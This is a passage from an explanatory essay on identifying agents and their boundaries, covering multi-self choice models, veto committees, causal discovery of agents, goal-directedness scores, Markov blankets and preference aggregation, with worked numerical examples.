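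This supports the Canadian result, using a different method in a different country. But it assumes that each person's tastes last from one survey to the next, instead of assuming that similar people share tastes. Contradictions of this kind are also sensitive to mistakes, because one careless purchase can create one. A single forgetful shopper could fail the one-person test and pass the two-person test because the second is harder to fail. The 2005 version includes an analysis of the tests' power to detect behaviour that doesn't fit the model, without which passing the two-person test would be hard to interpret.

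### Several selves in one person

Other economists have applied the idea of several decision-makers to one person's inconsistent choices. In an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a customer chooses chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Someone who always picked the highest dish in a fixed ranking wouldn't do this, because if steak ranks highest of the three, it ranks above chicken whether or not frog's legs are on the menu.

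Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, explain such choices using several rankings. Each choice only has to be the best available option according to at least one ranking. The customer's choices require two rankings, one with chicken above steak and one with steak above chicken. They propose using as few rankings as possible and consider an explanation less meaningful the more rankings it needs.

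They prove that N − 1 rankings are enough to explain any pattern of choices from N options. Suppose Alice does not choose curry when all five of her meals are available. We give each of the other four meals a ranking with that meal at the top and curry second. If she picks soup from some menu, the soup ranking explains it, and the same goes for the other three. If she picks curry, at least one other meal must be missing from the menu, and the ranking with that meal at the top now has curry as its best available option. Four selves are therefore enough to explain any of the roughly 310 billion ways Alice could choose one meal from each of the 26 menus with at least two meals.

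When there are many options, almost all patterns of choice need the full N − 1 rankings. If two rankings explained someone's choices among 20 dishes, that would be informative, because random choices would be very unlikely to fit. But this may be difficult to check. Demuynck (2010) shows in *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior* that deciding whether K rankings are enough is NP-complete for any K of two or more, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

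Even the smallest number of rankings may have little to do with the number of parts. Kalai and colleagues discuss a guest at a tea party who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, perhaps to avoid seeming greedy. She follows one simple rule, but explaining her choices among N slices takes log₂ N rankings, rounded up, which is seven for 100 slices. They also consider a voter who always chooses the median candidate on a left–right scale. With 100 candidates, explaining his choices takes more than 40 rankings. They suggest that he might be better explained as balancing two opposed motives in every choice. Their method can't represent this because it applies only one ranking to each choice.

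The method can also count too few agents. Suppose someone picks the most moral option available if it is moral enough, and otherwise picks whatever suits her best. She has two motives, but she would pass any test for a single set of preferences, because one ranking explains all her choices. That ranking puts the sufficiently moral options at the top, in order of morality, and the rest below them, in order of self-interest.

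Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, find that even a complete theory of how selves combine their preferences typically has no testable implications unless one limits the number of selves. Without a limit, one can explain each new inconsistency by adding more selves. The number of selves one may need grows linearly with the number of times a person's choices violate the rule that Luce and Raiffa's customer broke. In the working-paper version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2012), they show that under an additional assumption, at most five "reasons" are generically needed for each "mistake", so explaining the choices of someone who makes ten mistakes might take up to 50 selves.

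This resembles the household survey with too few goods, where a third member could explain any asymmetry. It also resembles factoring an option set with duplicates, which is always possible. A claim that a person has several selves needs a limit on how many there are, and that limit has to come from something other than the choices the selves are supposed to explain.

### Learning, errors and changing tastes

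The customer who switches to steak may have inferred from the frog's legs on the menu that the restaurant has a good chef, and he might trust only a good chef with a steak. Kalai and colleagues attribute this interpretation to the economist Amartya Sen. The customer would then have one set of preferences, but more confidence in the kitchen when the menu includes frog's legs. One could test this by telling him about the chef before showing him either menu. If he then orders the same dish from both, learning explains the switch better than a second self does.

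Errors can also make choices depend on the menu. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) describe a decision-maker who divides the value of every option by a factor that depends on the context. Random errors stay the same size, so a larger factor makes mistakes more likely. Suppose one dish is worth 2 more than another. In a common model of such errors, the odds of choosing the better dish over the other are e^(2/σ) to 1, where σ is the factor. If a longer menu raises σ from 1 to 4, the odds fall from about 7.4 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1, but the better dish is still the more common choice. A customer who reliably reverses his choice when frog's legs appear isn't making errors of this kind. Offering him each menu many times would show whether the reversal is reliable.

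In *Reason-based choice*, de Clippel and Eliaz study cases such as the compromise effect, in which people tend to choose an option because it lies between two others. For example, a shopper may prefer a mid-priced camera when shown a cheaper one and a more expensive one as well. De Clippel and Eliaz explain this as a bargain between selves, each of which ranks the options in its own way. The theory fits the feeling of being torn between price and quality, but a single shopper who suspects that extreme options are usually bad value would also pick the middle one.

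An individual's preferences can also vary persistently even over short periods, according to evidence cited by Kopylov (2019). If an experimenter shows all the short menus on Monday and all the long ones on Tuesday, an overnight change in preferences could look like a response to menu length. Mixing up the order prevents this, because the change will no longer coincide with the switch from short menus to long ones.

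Such experiments can rule out a particular lesson, a random slip or a passing mood, but they can't distinguish two selves who take turns according to the menu from one person whose tastes reliably depend on it. Both descriptions predict the same choice from every menu, so testing more menus won't help. Similarly, more receipts couldn't distinguish Petra from a couple who respond to every price exactly as she does.

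### Committees whose members hold vetoes

A person can refuse to choose between two things without contradicting themselves. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, imagines an agent that prefers both pepperoni pizza and mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and prefers a pizza with both toppings to a pizza with one. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. Its preferences are *incomplete*, because it ranks neither topping above the other. Nobody can get it to pay for each of a series of swaps that leaves it with the pizza it started with.

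Wentworth suggests that the agent might be a committee of two, in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each can veto any swap. They would both accept a swap to a pizza with both toppings, but one of them always blocks a swap from one topping to the other. He argues that a committee of this kind can represent any incomplete preferences that don't go in circles, as long as the number of possibilities is finite. The smallest such committee has as many members as the *order dimension* of the preferences, which is the number of separate scales needed so that one possibility is preferred to another exactly when it is higher on all of them.

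As with rankings, the number of committee members needed to represent an agent need not match anything inside it. For example, a diner might accept a new pizza only if it has everything on her old one and something more. With ten possible toppings, it takes a committee of ten to represent her, one member for each topping, though she may simply be cautious about giving things up.

Wentworth also uses committees to model preferences that depend on the past. Someone might prefer New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. Wentworth splits "New York" into two hidden states, one for each route, so that within each state the person's preferences no longer depend on the route. His main example is a financial market, which consists of many traders. Past trades change each trader's wealth and therefore what the market will buy. But one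 can add hidden states to any system whose behaviour depends on its past, including a single person who remembers a bad week in New York, so needing them does not show that a system contains more than one agent.

### When the committee signs a contract

Four years later, Wentworth withdrew part of the argument. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell credit Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, with persuading him that members who hold vetoes can often do better by agreeing in advance to give some of them up. Their example has two people, John and David, who share a pizza and value three of the toppings as follows:

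| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| **John** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **David** | 1 | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If they use their vetoes, they keep what they have, so John's average is 1.5 and David's is 2. If both give up these vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, so John's average rises to 2 and David's to 2.5.

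If the second offer comes 80 per cent of the time, the same deal would lower David's average from 2.6 to 2.2, so he would refuse. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomize. If John always gives up his veto but David gives his up with probability one quarter, they have anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the other 20 per cent of the time. John's average rises from 1.2 to 1.4, and David's from 2.6 to 2.8.

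Once both have given up their vetoes, the pair has a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. Wentworth and Lorell argue that committees have an incentive to keep making such contracts until they behave like a single utility maximizer. The incentive exists when the committee prefers one possibility to another but ranks neither against a third, as with pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy. In the 2019 pizza example, which doesn't meet this condition, one can give pepperoni and mushroom the same utility and assume that the agent won't swap them without a reason. Even without a contract, that committee of two is therefore indistinguishable from a single agent.

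Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a proof sketch and list several problems with it. John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract, but ignore the future when deciding on each swap. They also have to agree about which offers are likely. If John expects mostly offers to swap mushroom for anchovy and David expects mostly anchovy for pepperoni, each expects to lose more than he gains from the deal, and there may be no set of probabilities that both would accept. Bargaining can also break down. So a group that still has incomplete preferences may be badly organized, or its members may disagree about what will happen next.

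A group that has completed its preferences may still contain more than one agent. Under the contract, anyone who saw only John and David's swaps would see one consistent customer who likes pepperoni best. But John still likes anchovy least and David still likes it most, and they would go back to vetoing each other's swaps if the contract ended.

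## Can internal structure show which part is the agent?

Cancelling John and David's contract would reveal the two sets of tastes behind their swaps. Some methods look for agents this way, by changing part of a system and seeing what else changes. Others look for a boundary in the system's statistics without changing it.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe doesn't qualify, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. But a firm charging exactly the price that maximizes its profit would probably change that price if it found out that customers had become more sensitive to price.

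They work with *causal graphs*, which have a variable for each feature of a situation and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. They add *mechanism variables* to these graphs. Each one describes how an ordinary variable depends on its direct causes, so the mechanism of a decision is the policy behind it.

Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The graph's three ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. The choice affects the position, which affects whether the mouse gets the cheese. The three mechanisms are the mouse's policy, how slippery the ice is, and where the cheese usually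 is.

A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.3. If either the ice or the cheese changes, so does the best choice:

| | Cheese usually on the right | Cheese usually on the left |
|---|---|---|
| **Mouse usually goes where it chose** | right | left |
| **Mouse usually slips the other way** | left | right |

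### From experiments to agents

Kenton and colleagues first find the arrows. For each pair of variables, they hold all the others fixed, vary one of the pair and check whether the other changes. They do this for the mechanisms as well as the ordinary variables. They keep each change to a mechanism in place for many rounds, so that the mouse has time to learn about the new conditions. The mouse's policy changes when the ice changes and when the cheese moves, so each of those mechanisms has an arrow to the policy. The policy has no arrow to either of them, because changing where the mouse goes doesn't change how slippery the ice is or where the cheese is put.

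The next step separates what the mouse wants from what is merely useful to it. Take an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V. Kenton and colleagues call it *terminal* if it passes two tests:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after they cut W off from everything it affects, and
- V's mechanism stops responding after they cut V off from everything it affects.

The arrow from the cheese to the policy passes both tests. It passes the first because getting the cheese has no further effects in the graph, so there is nothing to cut. It passes the second because the mouse would have no reason to change its policy when the cheese moved if its choice had no effect on where it ended up. The arrow from the ice to the policy fails the first test, because the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if its position made no difference to getting the cheese.

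A variable counts as a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and as a goal if a terminal arrow leads out of it. So the mouse's choice is a decision, the cheese is a goal, and the mouse's position is neither. In a simple chain of events where no mechanism responds to any other, there are no terminal arrows, so the procedure finds no agents.

### Which decisions belong to the same agent

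The last step groups the decisions and goals into agents. Two of them belong to the same agent exactly when a chain of terminal arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point.

Kenton and colleagues apply this rule to an *actor-critic* system, a common design for AI systems that learn from rewards. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor uses these estimates to pick an action. The actor's goal is a high estimate for the action it picks, while the critic's goal is for that estimate to match the actual reward. One terminal arrow links the actor's decision to its goal, and another links the critic's decision to its goal. No terminal arrow connects the two pairs, so the procedure finds two agents.

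The experiments also show that if actions start to have different effects, the critic revises its estimates and the actor then changes what it does. But if we hold the critic's rule fixed, the actor keeps acting as before.

A graph with fewer variables shows the same system as a single agent that acts to gain reward. Kenton and colleagues consider this graph accurate too, though less detailed than the one with two agents. They reject a third diagram, in which the critic is an agent and the actor is just a mechanism. That diagram implies that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings or its reward, which would be a serious mistake in a safety analysis.

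Teams are harder for the procedure because it groups decisions by the goals they respond to. It therefore counts separate goals, even when we want to count separate decision-makers. Kenton and colleagues discuss an *assistance game*, in which a robot helps a human and can learn about her preferences only from her actions. The human and robot share one goal, and all their decisions respond to it, so the procedure assigns every decision to one agent. They count this as an error. The procedure would also treat Winks and Kane as one agent if both cared only about creating a chance. If Winks cared about his passing statistics instead, his decision would respond to a different goal, and the procedure would find two agents.

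They suggest that memory might help fix this. Winks's best pass depends on Kane's rule for running, and Kane's best run depends on Winks's rule for passing. The decisions of one person who remembers everything don't depend on each other in a circle, so one could split up any proposed agent whose decision rules have this circular dependence. That would separate Winks from Kane, but it could also split a forgetful person.

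The procedure can miss agents as well as merge them. It misses any agent whose choice affects its own goal only because another agent adapts to its policy.

### What the experiments take for granted

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under several assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that no two agents share a goal. The experimenter must also choose the variables in advance, and that choice affects which of them turn out to be decisions.

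They illustrate this with a thermometer. If the variables are the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If we instead leave out the readings, the thermometer becomes the goal. Each answer makes sense for its own set of variables, so we can't say which part is the decision until we have chosen the variables.

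The answer also depends on how much time and help a system gets to adapt. Suppose a heater starts to cool the room instead of warming it. A thermostat already on the wall will keep turning the heater on when the room is cold, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, an AI system's trained policy usually isn't an agent if training has stopped, but the policy and its training process together are. Kenton and colleagues think this helps explain where the goal-directedness of simple agents comes from. It also puts the agent's boundary far from where most people would draw it, since the agent now includes a design process or a training run.

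Finally, Kenton's procedure requires someone to specify which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that one can draw essentially the same model of a mouse with or without labelled mechanisms. The procedure finds an agent only in the version with labelled mechanisms.

### Measuring how well a goal explains behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues propose a score instead of a yes-or-no test. Following Dennett, they judge a goal by how well it helps predict behaviour. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares two predictions of a system's decisions, one based on the assumption that the system is pursuing a given goal and the other on the assumption that it chooses at random.

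Not everything that pursues a goal does so perfectly, so the first prediction needs to allow for different levels of skill. For each average level of success, MacDermott and colleagues find the policy that reaches it while being otherwise as random as possible. Let M be the set of all these policies. If π is the system's actual policy, the score is

MEG(π) = max over π* in M of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | o_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

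The sum runs over the system's decisions D. The information available for a decision is o_D, the number of options is n_D, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. The logarithms are natural. The first term measures how well π* predicts the decision, and the second measures how well a random guess predicts it.

In their worked example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is to the left or the right, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. For a single decision like this, each policy in M makes the probability of an option proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the mouse picks the better option. The best fit is β = log 2, which gives the right direction a probability of 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log-probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random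 guessing gives log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

If we don't know the goal, we can choose some variables it might concern and take the highest score the system gets for any utility function over them. These variables mustn't include the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does.

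### Scoring a part against the whole

The formula applies to any set of decisions, so we can compare Winks, Kane and the pair. Suppose this time that Kane can see the pass before he runs. Winks picks a channel by tossing a coin, and Kane always follows the ball. Winks's choice therefore makes no difference to whether they create a chance, so Winks scores 0. Kane and the pair each score 0.69. Here the measure correctly locates the goal-directed behaviour in Kane.

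Now suppose they move at the same moment, as in the original example, and both always go left. Each scores 0.69, since the other's habit makes left the only good choice. The pair's score depends on how we describe it. It is 1.39, the maximum for two choices between two options, if we treat the moves as separate decisions, but only 0.69 if we treat them as a single decision among four options. A single planner who wanted only a chance would be indifferent between the two channels, so the least committal prediction is that the planner uses each half the time. Two players who can't see each other can be sure of a chance only if each sticks to one channel, as these two do.

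That seems to favour two agents, but the evidence is weak. A single planner who wanted a chance on the left in particular would also score 1.39. Larger sets of decisions can also score higher simply because they provide more evidence, so comparing raw scores favours a whole over its parts.

The measure also doesn't show whether a system helps or hinders a goal. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, so a player who ruined every chance would score as highly as one who created them. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give a negative score to anything that does worse than random.

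Accidents are a more serious problem. If a rock could have been any of ten sizes, and only its actual size blocks the pipe, the formula gives it a score of log 10 = 2.30 for blocking the pipe. Kenton's experiments would rule out the rock as an agent because it doesn't adapt when the pipe changes. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a goal may predict behaviour only in the conditions where it was measured, and suggest that testing under changed conditions could help.

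Kenton's method is also better at telling ends from means. In the icy example, the mouse's choice affects the cheese only through the mouse's position. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the best goal about position scores at least as high as the best goal about cheese. So the score can't show that the mouse wants the cheese, but cutting the link between position and cheese would.

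### Experiments in a small world

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. An agent tries to get from the top left corner to the top right without stepping onto the cliff between them, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. They first made the agent act at random part of the time. As the share of random actions rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the score for the world's actual reward fell from 2.4 to nearly 0, and the best score they found for any goal fell from 26.1 to about 0.1.

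They then made the task easier by increasing the number of goal squares from one to four, using a policy that was optimal each time:

| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Best score found for any goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

They explain the fall in the middle column by saying that success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. This fits the first three rows, but not the rise from 16.8 to 18.9. The last column stays high because the agent heads for the nearest goal squares, and a goal limited to those squares predicts its route well. With one goal square, the best score found is lower than the score for the actual reward. This can happen because the search trains a neural network to represent the goal and may miss the best goal, so the score it finds is only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

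Both experiments involve a single agent whose boundary was already clear. They show that the score responds sensibly to skill and mostly does so to difficulty, but they don't test whether it can pick out the agent from several candidates.

### Boundaries made of statistical independence

Kenton's procedure and MEG both need candidate decisions to work on. *Markov blankets*, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, offer a way to look for boundaries without them. The Markov blanket of a group of variables is the smallest set of other variables that makes the group independent of everything else. If z is the group, b its blanket and s the rest, then

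p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) · p(z | b).

Once we know b, learning about s gives us no further information about z. We can read a variable's blanket off a causal graph without loops. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) explains that the blanket consists of the variable's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

Take the walker who can look out of the window. Rain affects what she sees, and what she sees affects whether she takes an umbrella. Rain and the umbrella together determine whether she gets wet, and getting wet affects whether she shivers. Here are the blankets of some groups in this graph:

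| Group | Blanket | Left outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | view, rain, wet | shivering |
| **View and umbrella** | rain, wet | shivering |
| **Rain and view** | umbrella, wet | shivering |
| **Shivering** | wet | rain, view, umbrella |

"View and umbrella" is a reasonable description of the walker as an agent, since it includes what she sees and what she does about it. But "rain and view" also has a blanket, as does every one of the 30 groups that leave out at least one of the five variables. For 20 of these groups, the blanket is trivial because it contains everything outside the group. For the other ten, at least one variable lies outside both the group and its blanket.

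A blanket also doesn't show which side is the agent, because z and s are independent of each other given b. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, note that a blanket's statistics contain the "policy" of both the environment and the object inside. Cartesian frames have a similar symmetry, since swapping a frame's rows and columns exchanges the agent and the environment.

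### Is a blanket a real boundary?

Markov blankets became controversial because of the *free energy principle*, a mathematical framework developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. It treats any object that persists as having a Markov blanket, which separates its internal states from its surroundings. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues objected that this confuses two kinds of blanket. A "Pearl blanket" is a tool for reasoning about a model, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be, or at least approximate, an actual boundary, such as the one between a cell and its surroundings. Finding a Pearl blanket therefore doesn't establish that there is a Friston blanket. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) welcome this distinction in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*.

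In the walker's graph, for example, if we leave out what she sees and draw an arrow straight from rain to umbrella, the umbrella's blanket shrinks from three variables to two. Her hallway hasn't changed, so at least some features of a blanket come from the model.

Ramstead (2021) criticizes the distinction in *The empire strikes back*. But Beck and Ramstead (2025) concede that a blanket "merely indicates a possible partitioning" of a system into two interacting parts. They still think blankets are useful for classifying objects, because an object's boundary contains everything about how it interacts with its surroundings.

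Critics have also argued that some systems the theory ought to cover have no Markov blanket. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that essentially all systems have one as the number of dimensions grows. The argument relies on "soft" blankets, which don't completely seal off the inside. The reply may preserve the theory's claim to be general, but it makes blankets less useful for finding agents, because if nearly every system has one, having one is little evidence of being an agent.

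A more technical dispute is about when blankets exist. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) presents two models in which the lack of a direct connection between inside and outside doesn't guarantee a blanket. Beck and Ramstead accept that a system's long-run statistics often lack a blanket even when its wiring seems to provide one, but they look at whole histories instead. If inside and outside affect each other only through the boundary, and their random disturbances are independent, then their histories are independent once we know the boundary's entire history.

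Beck and Ramstead use this idea in an algorithm that looks for blankets in recordings of many small elements. It labels each element as inside an object, on its boundary or outside it, and favours the labelling that gives the simplest account of how everything moves. The labels can change over time, so the algorithm can follow a flame along a fuse while the burning material keeps changing. In principle, it could also follow a company whose staff come and go. They report that it correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, a simulated cell and the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaotic motion.

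Most of these aren't agents in any ordinary sense. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) applies the algorithm to product design and treats a cup's surface as its Markov blanket. The paper notes that the algorithm finds whichever blanket the data most strongly support, with no guidance about what that blanket should mean.

Blankets are even less useful for telling one agent from several. Beck and Ramstead count two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave the same way, whatever is inside. A couple and a single shopper who respond identically to every price would therefore be the same type. To tell them apart, we would have to look for further blankets inside the household, but we could also find those inside a single brain.

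### Tests based on dynamics and information

Researchers have recently proposed several ways to look for signs of agency in how a system changes. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, divide systems into three classes. A Class I system only reacts to its input. A Class II system has a memory but follows fixed rules. In a Class III system, the rules themselves change because of what the system has done. They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are, and that this is a fact about the system rather than the observer's frame.

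This could rule out some candidate parts. If one component of a machine always follows the same rule, that component can't be the agent on this account, though the whole machine might be. But the test is little use for ruling out systems that are too large, because a system belongs to the highest class found anywhere inside it. If the walker is in Class III, so are the walker with her umbrella and the building she works in. Kagan and colleagues mention fuzzy boundaries and nested systems as reasons agency is hard to identify.

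In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) distinguishes being a persistent object from having control. For persistence, he asks whether there are states from which some feasible action always keeps the system safe, whatever random events occur. For control, he uses *empowerment*, the most information that a choice of actions can transmit to a later outcome outside the system. An agent with only one possible action has 0 bits of empowerment, while one that can reliably bring about either of two outcomes has 1 bit.

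Tsiokos tests these measures in a small simulated world driven partly by an outside schedule. In one check, wrongly treating the schedule as the agent's own choice makes the agent appear to have 1 bit of empowerment, but the correct model gives 0. This is the same mistake as counting the rain among the walker's choices. The calculation can't reveal the mistake, because one has to specify what the agent chooses beforehand.

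Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, criticize Kenton's approach, among others, for modelling agents from the outside instead of explaining what initiates their actions. In their model, an agent has a higher level with its own laws, which the laws of its parts don't determine, and this level controls the parts through feedback. Finding such laws in a team would be a reason to treat the team as more than its members. However, they deliberately take the boundary between system and environment as given and don't explain how it arises.

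In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) asks more directly whether a group of AI agents is a mere collection or an integrated whole. He looks for *synergy*, which is information that the parts provide together but not separately. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes his experiment, in which ten agents each propose a whole number and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know the group's size or each other's guesses, and are told only whether the total is too high or too low. Groups with no special instructions showed strong synergy over time but little coordination. Riedl concludes that effective groups need both shared objectives and members who contribute different things.

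Synergy alone doesn't show that a group is a single agent. Suppose that switches at the top and bottom of a staircase control the same lamp, and that each is up half the time, independently of the other. The position of one switch gives no information about whether the lamp is on, but the two positions together determine it. The switches therefore have a full bit of synergy, but like the panel of light switches, they are not an agent. Riedl's groups are more interesting because he also examines how they change over time and how well they perform.

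### What each method needs and what it returns

The methods differ most in how much someone has to decide before using them:

| Method | What one has to supply | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal discovery of agents** | variables, labelled mechanisms, and experiments that let the system adapt | decisions and goals, grouped into agents |
| **Maximum entropy goal-directedness** | candidate decisions, possible goals, and the ability to try other policies | a score for each candidate |
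| **Markov blanket detection** | recordings of many elements over time | possible boundaries, with no indication of which enclose agents |
| **Information-processing classes** | a system with a known boundary | whether it meets one necessary condition |
| **Empowerment** | a list of actions, outcomes and a time span | how much control the actions give |
| **Synergy** | known members and a record of what they do | whether the group carries information that its members lack |

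Only blanket detection proposes boundaries that nobody has suggested, and only causal discovery groups decisions into agents. One could first use blanket detection to propose boundaries, then change the surroundings to see which of the enclosed systems adapt. This would rule out the cup, but it wouldn't settle whether Winks and Kane are one agent or two, because causal discovery's grouping rule merges agents who share a goal.

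Few applications of causal discovery or goal-directedness scores seem to have appeared since 2025. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) cites Kenton's definition of an agent as one of several in use. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that formal measures of goal-directedness contain conceptual ambiguities that are hard to resolve.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment. The researchers had a language model find its way to a goal on a grid, compared its moves with the best possible ones, and examined its internal activity. The model had a rough internal map of its own position and the goal's, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. This is better evidence that a goal guides the model than its moves alone would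 be. But the experiment treats the whole model as the agent from the start, so it doesn't test whether a part of the model, or a larger system that contains it, would be a better candidate for the agent.

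## When do several agents make up one agent?

Causal discovery merges agents who share a goal, which suggests that a shared goal could make several agents one. We need some such criterion because any group of people has joint options. The tensor product combines the options even of the two strangers choosing lunch in different cities, and their joint options factor exactly. Ten people form 1,013 groups of two or more, all with joint options, but few of those groups are worth calling agents.

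### Adding up what the members want

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about the goals of a group that respects its members' preferences. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, presents it in terms of lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. A standard version makes three assumptions:

- Each member ranks lotteries by their expected utility.
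- The group also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using a utility function of its own.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices. If we also require the group to prefer whatever all its members prefer, we can choose weights that aren't negative.

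An example shows why. Nina and Omar, the couple with the books and wine, are planning a holiday, and their utilities are:

| | Stay at home | Beach | Mountains | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nina** | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| **Omar** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

A lottery with a 60 per cent chance of the beach, a 30 per cent chance of the mountains and a 10 per cent chance of staying at home has an expected utility of 6 for Nina and 3 for Omar, the same as their utilities for the city. Since both are indifferent between the lottery and the city, the couple must be too. If the couple's utility is 0 for staying at home, 10 for the beach and 20 for the mountains, its utility for the city has to be 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 12, which is Nina's utility plus twice Omar's. The couple can decide how much the beach matters compared with the mountains, but that decision determines the weights on Nina's and Omar's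 utilities, and therefore the couple's utility for every other option.

Someone who cares about fairness might reject this. Suppose the couple judges each holiday by how much the less happy partner enjoys it. The city then scores 3 and the other three outcomes score 0, so the couple strictly prefers the city to the lottery even though neither partner does. To satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions, the couple would have to ignore the fact that the lottery always leaves at least one partner with nothing.

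The theorem assumes that a group has preferences and works out what form they take, so it doesn't show that the group is an agent. Even the two strangers satisfy its conclusion. Each picks a favourite lunch, and neither choice affects the other person, so together they maximize every weighted sum of their utilities with positive weights. It is therefore easy to find a group utility function that fits their behaviour.

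### When the members expect different things

Harsanyi's result also requires the members to agree on how likely each outcome is. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which they disagree. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

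Suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with weight r on Alice's and 1 − r on Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. The colour doesn't enter into any of these scores. The robot could instead treat the colour as a bet, and give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green:

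| Robot's rule | What it does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **r below 1/3** | gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| **r between 1/3 and 2/3** | splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| **r above 2/3** | gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |
| **Bet on the colour** | gives the cake to whoever was right | 27 | 27 |

Both owners prefer the bet to splitting the cake, and no fixed weight gives them 27 each. When r is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two actions tie, so the robot could choose between them by colour, but one owner would still expect at most 20.

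The bet is *Pareto-optimal*, which is another term for efficient in the sense used for households. Critch and Russell prove that every Pareto-optimal policy changes the weights as the robot makes observations. If owner j starts with weight wⱼ and gave probability Pⱼ(o) to what the robot has seen, the new weight is proportional to

wⱼ · Pⱼ(o).

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 for splitting it. The robot must also use each owner's own beliefs to estimate how much an action will benefit that owner. If the owners have the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the ratio never changes, as with Harsanyi's fixed weights. If both thought red and green equally likely, the bet would be worth only 15 to each, and they would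 rather split the cake.

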